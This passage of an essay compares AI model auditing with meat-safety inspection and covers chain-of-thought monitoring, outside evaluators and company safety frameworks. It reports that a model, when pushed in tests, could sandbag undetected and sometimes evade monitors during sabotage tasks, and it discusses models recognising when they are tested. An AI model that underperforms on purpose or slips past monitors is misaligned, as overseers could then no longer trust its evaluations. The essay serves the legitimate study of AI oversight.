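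Reviewing the training data and development records is useful in other ways. Casper and colleagues pointed to researchers who found overlooked hateful and child-abuse material in widely used datasets. Like inspecting a HACCP plan, such a review can reveal a likely source of trouble and help auditors decide where to test, but it can't show what the finished model will do.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

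Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers have people and other AI models check these steps for signs of misbehavior. In 2025, OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called this method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which was released on September 3, 2026, can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it could sometimes evade the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra concealed a second line of reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

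OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior. That is encouraging, but it is harder to interpret if the monitor that raised the flags relied on written reasoning. If both models misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the monitor caught 80 of the older model's cases but only 40 of Astra's, the number of flags would halve without any improvement in behavior. OpenAI's evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so nothing shows that Astra evaded the monitor in the simulation. To rule that out, OpenAI would have to know what share of each model's misbehavior the monitor caught.

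Future model designs could increase the difficulty. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more computation without writing it down. Several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. Meat inspection differs in this respect, because bacteriologists have never needed meatpackers' agreement to keep Salmonella detectable.

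### Where bacteria and AI models differ

If a proper random survey finds Salmonella on 35 percent of chickens, about 35 percent of untested chickens carry it too, because being tested doesn't affect whether a chicken carries the bacteria. An AI tester can't assume that a model behaves the same way outside tests, because the model may recognize when it is being tested. Finding fewer problems can even be a bad sign. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was overt enough for OpenAI to catch, and wrote that it could become more concerned if future models displayed much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

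But people in the food business do react to tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, in which a manufacturer sold baby formula contaminated with the chemical melamine and thousands of babies went to hospital. Suppliers had added melamine to diluted milk because the usual protein test measures nitrogen, and melamine is rich in nitrogen. The test gave them a reason to create the hazard. Training an AI model against a particular test could have a similar effect, because it rewards the model for passing whether or not the underlying problem is gone. For this reason, METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train its models against their written reasoning, since such training could teach them to hide misbehavior.

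Another difference favors behavior-only testing. An inspector can never see Salmonella, but a tester can sometimes see the dangerous behavior itself. If a model writes working instructions for a weapon or breaks into a computer during a test, the tester knows without laboratory analysis that it can. The third step of the meat argument, that most of what inspectors find is harmless, therefore doesn't carry over to AI. Bad behavior in a test is strong evidence of danger, much stronger than good behavior is of safety.

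Tests are also easier to repeat on models than on meat. A laboratory that tests 51 chickens can only infer the condition of the rest, whereas all copies of a model with the same weights and settings are the same product, which testers can question as often as they like. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues on similar grounds that AI is well suited to black-box audits, and that these should be the minimum because they show how the actual system responds. This is a good reason to keep behavioral tests, but the paper also claims that their results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, which the later evidence on test recognition contradicts.

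### Company frameworks and outside auditors

The fifth step makes companies responsible for controlling hazards and uses independent testing to check their work. AI companies already do the first part voluntarily. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The company tests its own models against them and decides which safeguards are enough, much as a slaughterhouse writes its own HACCP plan. OpenAI has been strict with itself at least once, when it declared that Astra had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity and added protections before releasing it.

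AI regulation largely lacks the second part, the regulator's own test. FSIS takes its own Salmonella samples from a plant and compares them with a limit that the plant did not choose. Coglianese and Crum thought that regulators would struggle to set comparable performance tests for general-purpose AI, because people use it in so many ways. A HACCP-style rule for AI would therefore rely even more on the company's own plan than the meat rule does. Meat regulators learned how much a system of company plans depends on an enforceable outside test when the Supreme Beef ruling took away FSIS's power to close a plant for failing the Salmonella standard.

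METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far current outside testing falls short. OpenAI gave METR access to the model, its raw written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR understood that this review would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR wrote that checking whether models are merely learning to evade monitoring "requires deep access to internal systems", which the usual pre-release evaluation does not include.

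Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. They describe the first as the peak of current practice. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, because it gives auditors more access to non-public information and relies less on the company's word. They say the top two levels are not feasible yet, including the fourth, at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They also want auditors to look at the whole organization, including models it uses only internally, and to update their findings as systems change.

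Their strongest evidence on company self-checking comes from aviation. By the time of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the US aviation regulator was letting Boeing certify 96 percent of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39 percent of the employees who were meant to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from managers, and 29 percent feared consequences for raising safety concerns. Slaughterhouse inspectors described similar fears among plant workers. Better tests alone would not solve this problem in an AI company, because it comes from employees' incentives.

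Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, would be the closest counterpart to inspectors stationed in a meat plant. Casper and colleagues suggested hosting auditors in secure rooms on a developer's premises, where they could examine a model fully with minimal risk of a leak. They pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 experts to inspect nuclear facilities. A resident evaluator could also read incident reports as they arrive and talk to worried staff, which is hard for a visitor with a list of test questions. But companies have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it, and an evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill could lose access after an unwelcome finding.

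The sixth step, that the government's carcass-by-carcass work can shrink, has no real counterpart in AI. Meat reformers wanted to reassign inspectors whom the law had kept in plants since 1906, but AI companies have never had comparable inspectors. Critics make four claims about inspection by the senses. Only one, that it is insufficient, clearly applies to behavior-only testing, and it supports adding other checks.

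Companies do some of the continuous checking themselves. OpenAI says it monitors every task in which outside customers' copies of Astra use tools. An embedded evaluator could slip known examples of misbehavior into the monitored tasks and count how many the monitor flags. This would give outsiders an estimate of the monitor's sensitivity that did not come from the company.
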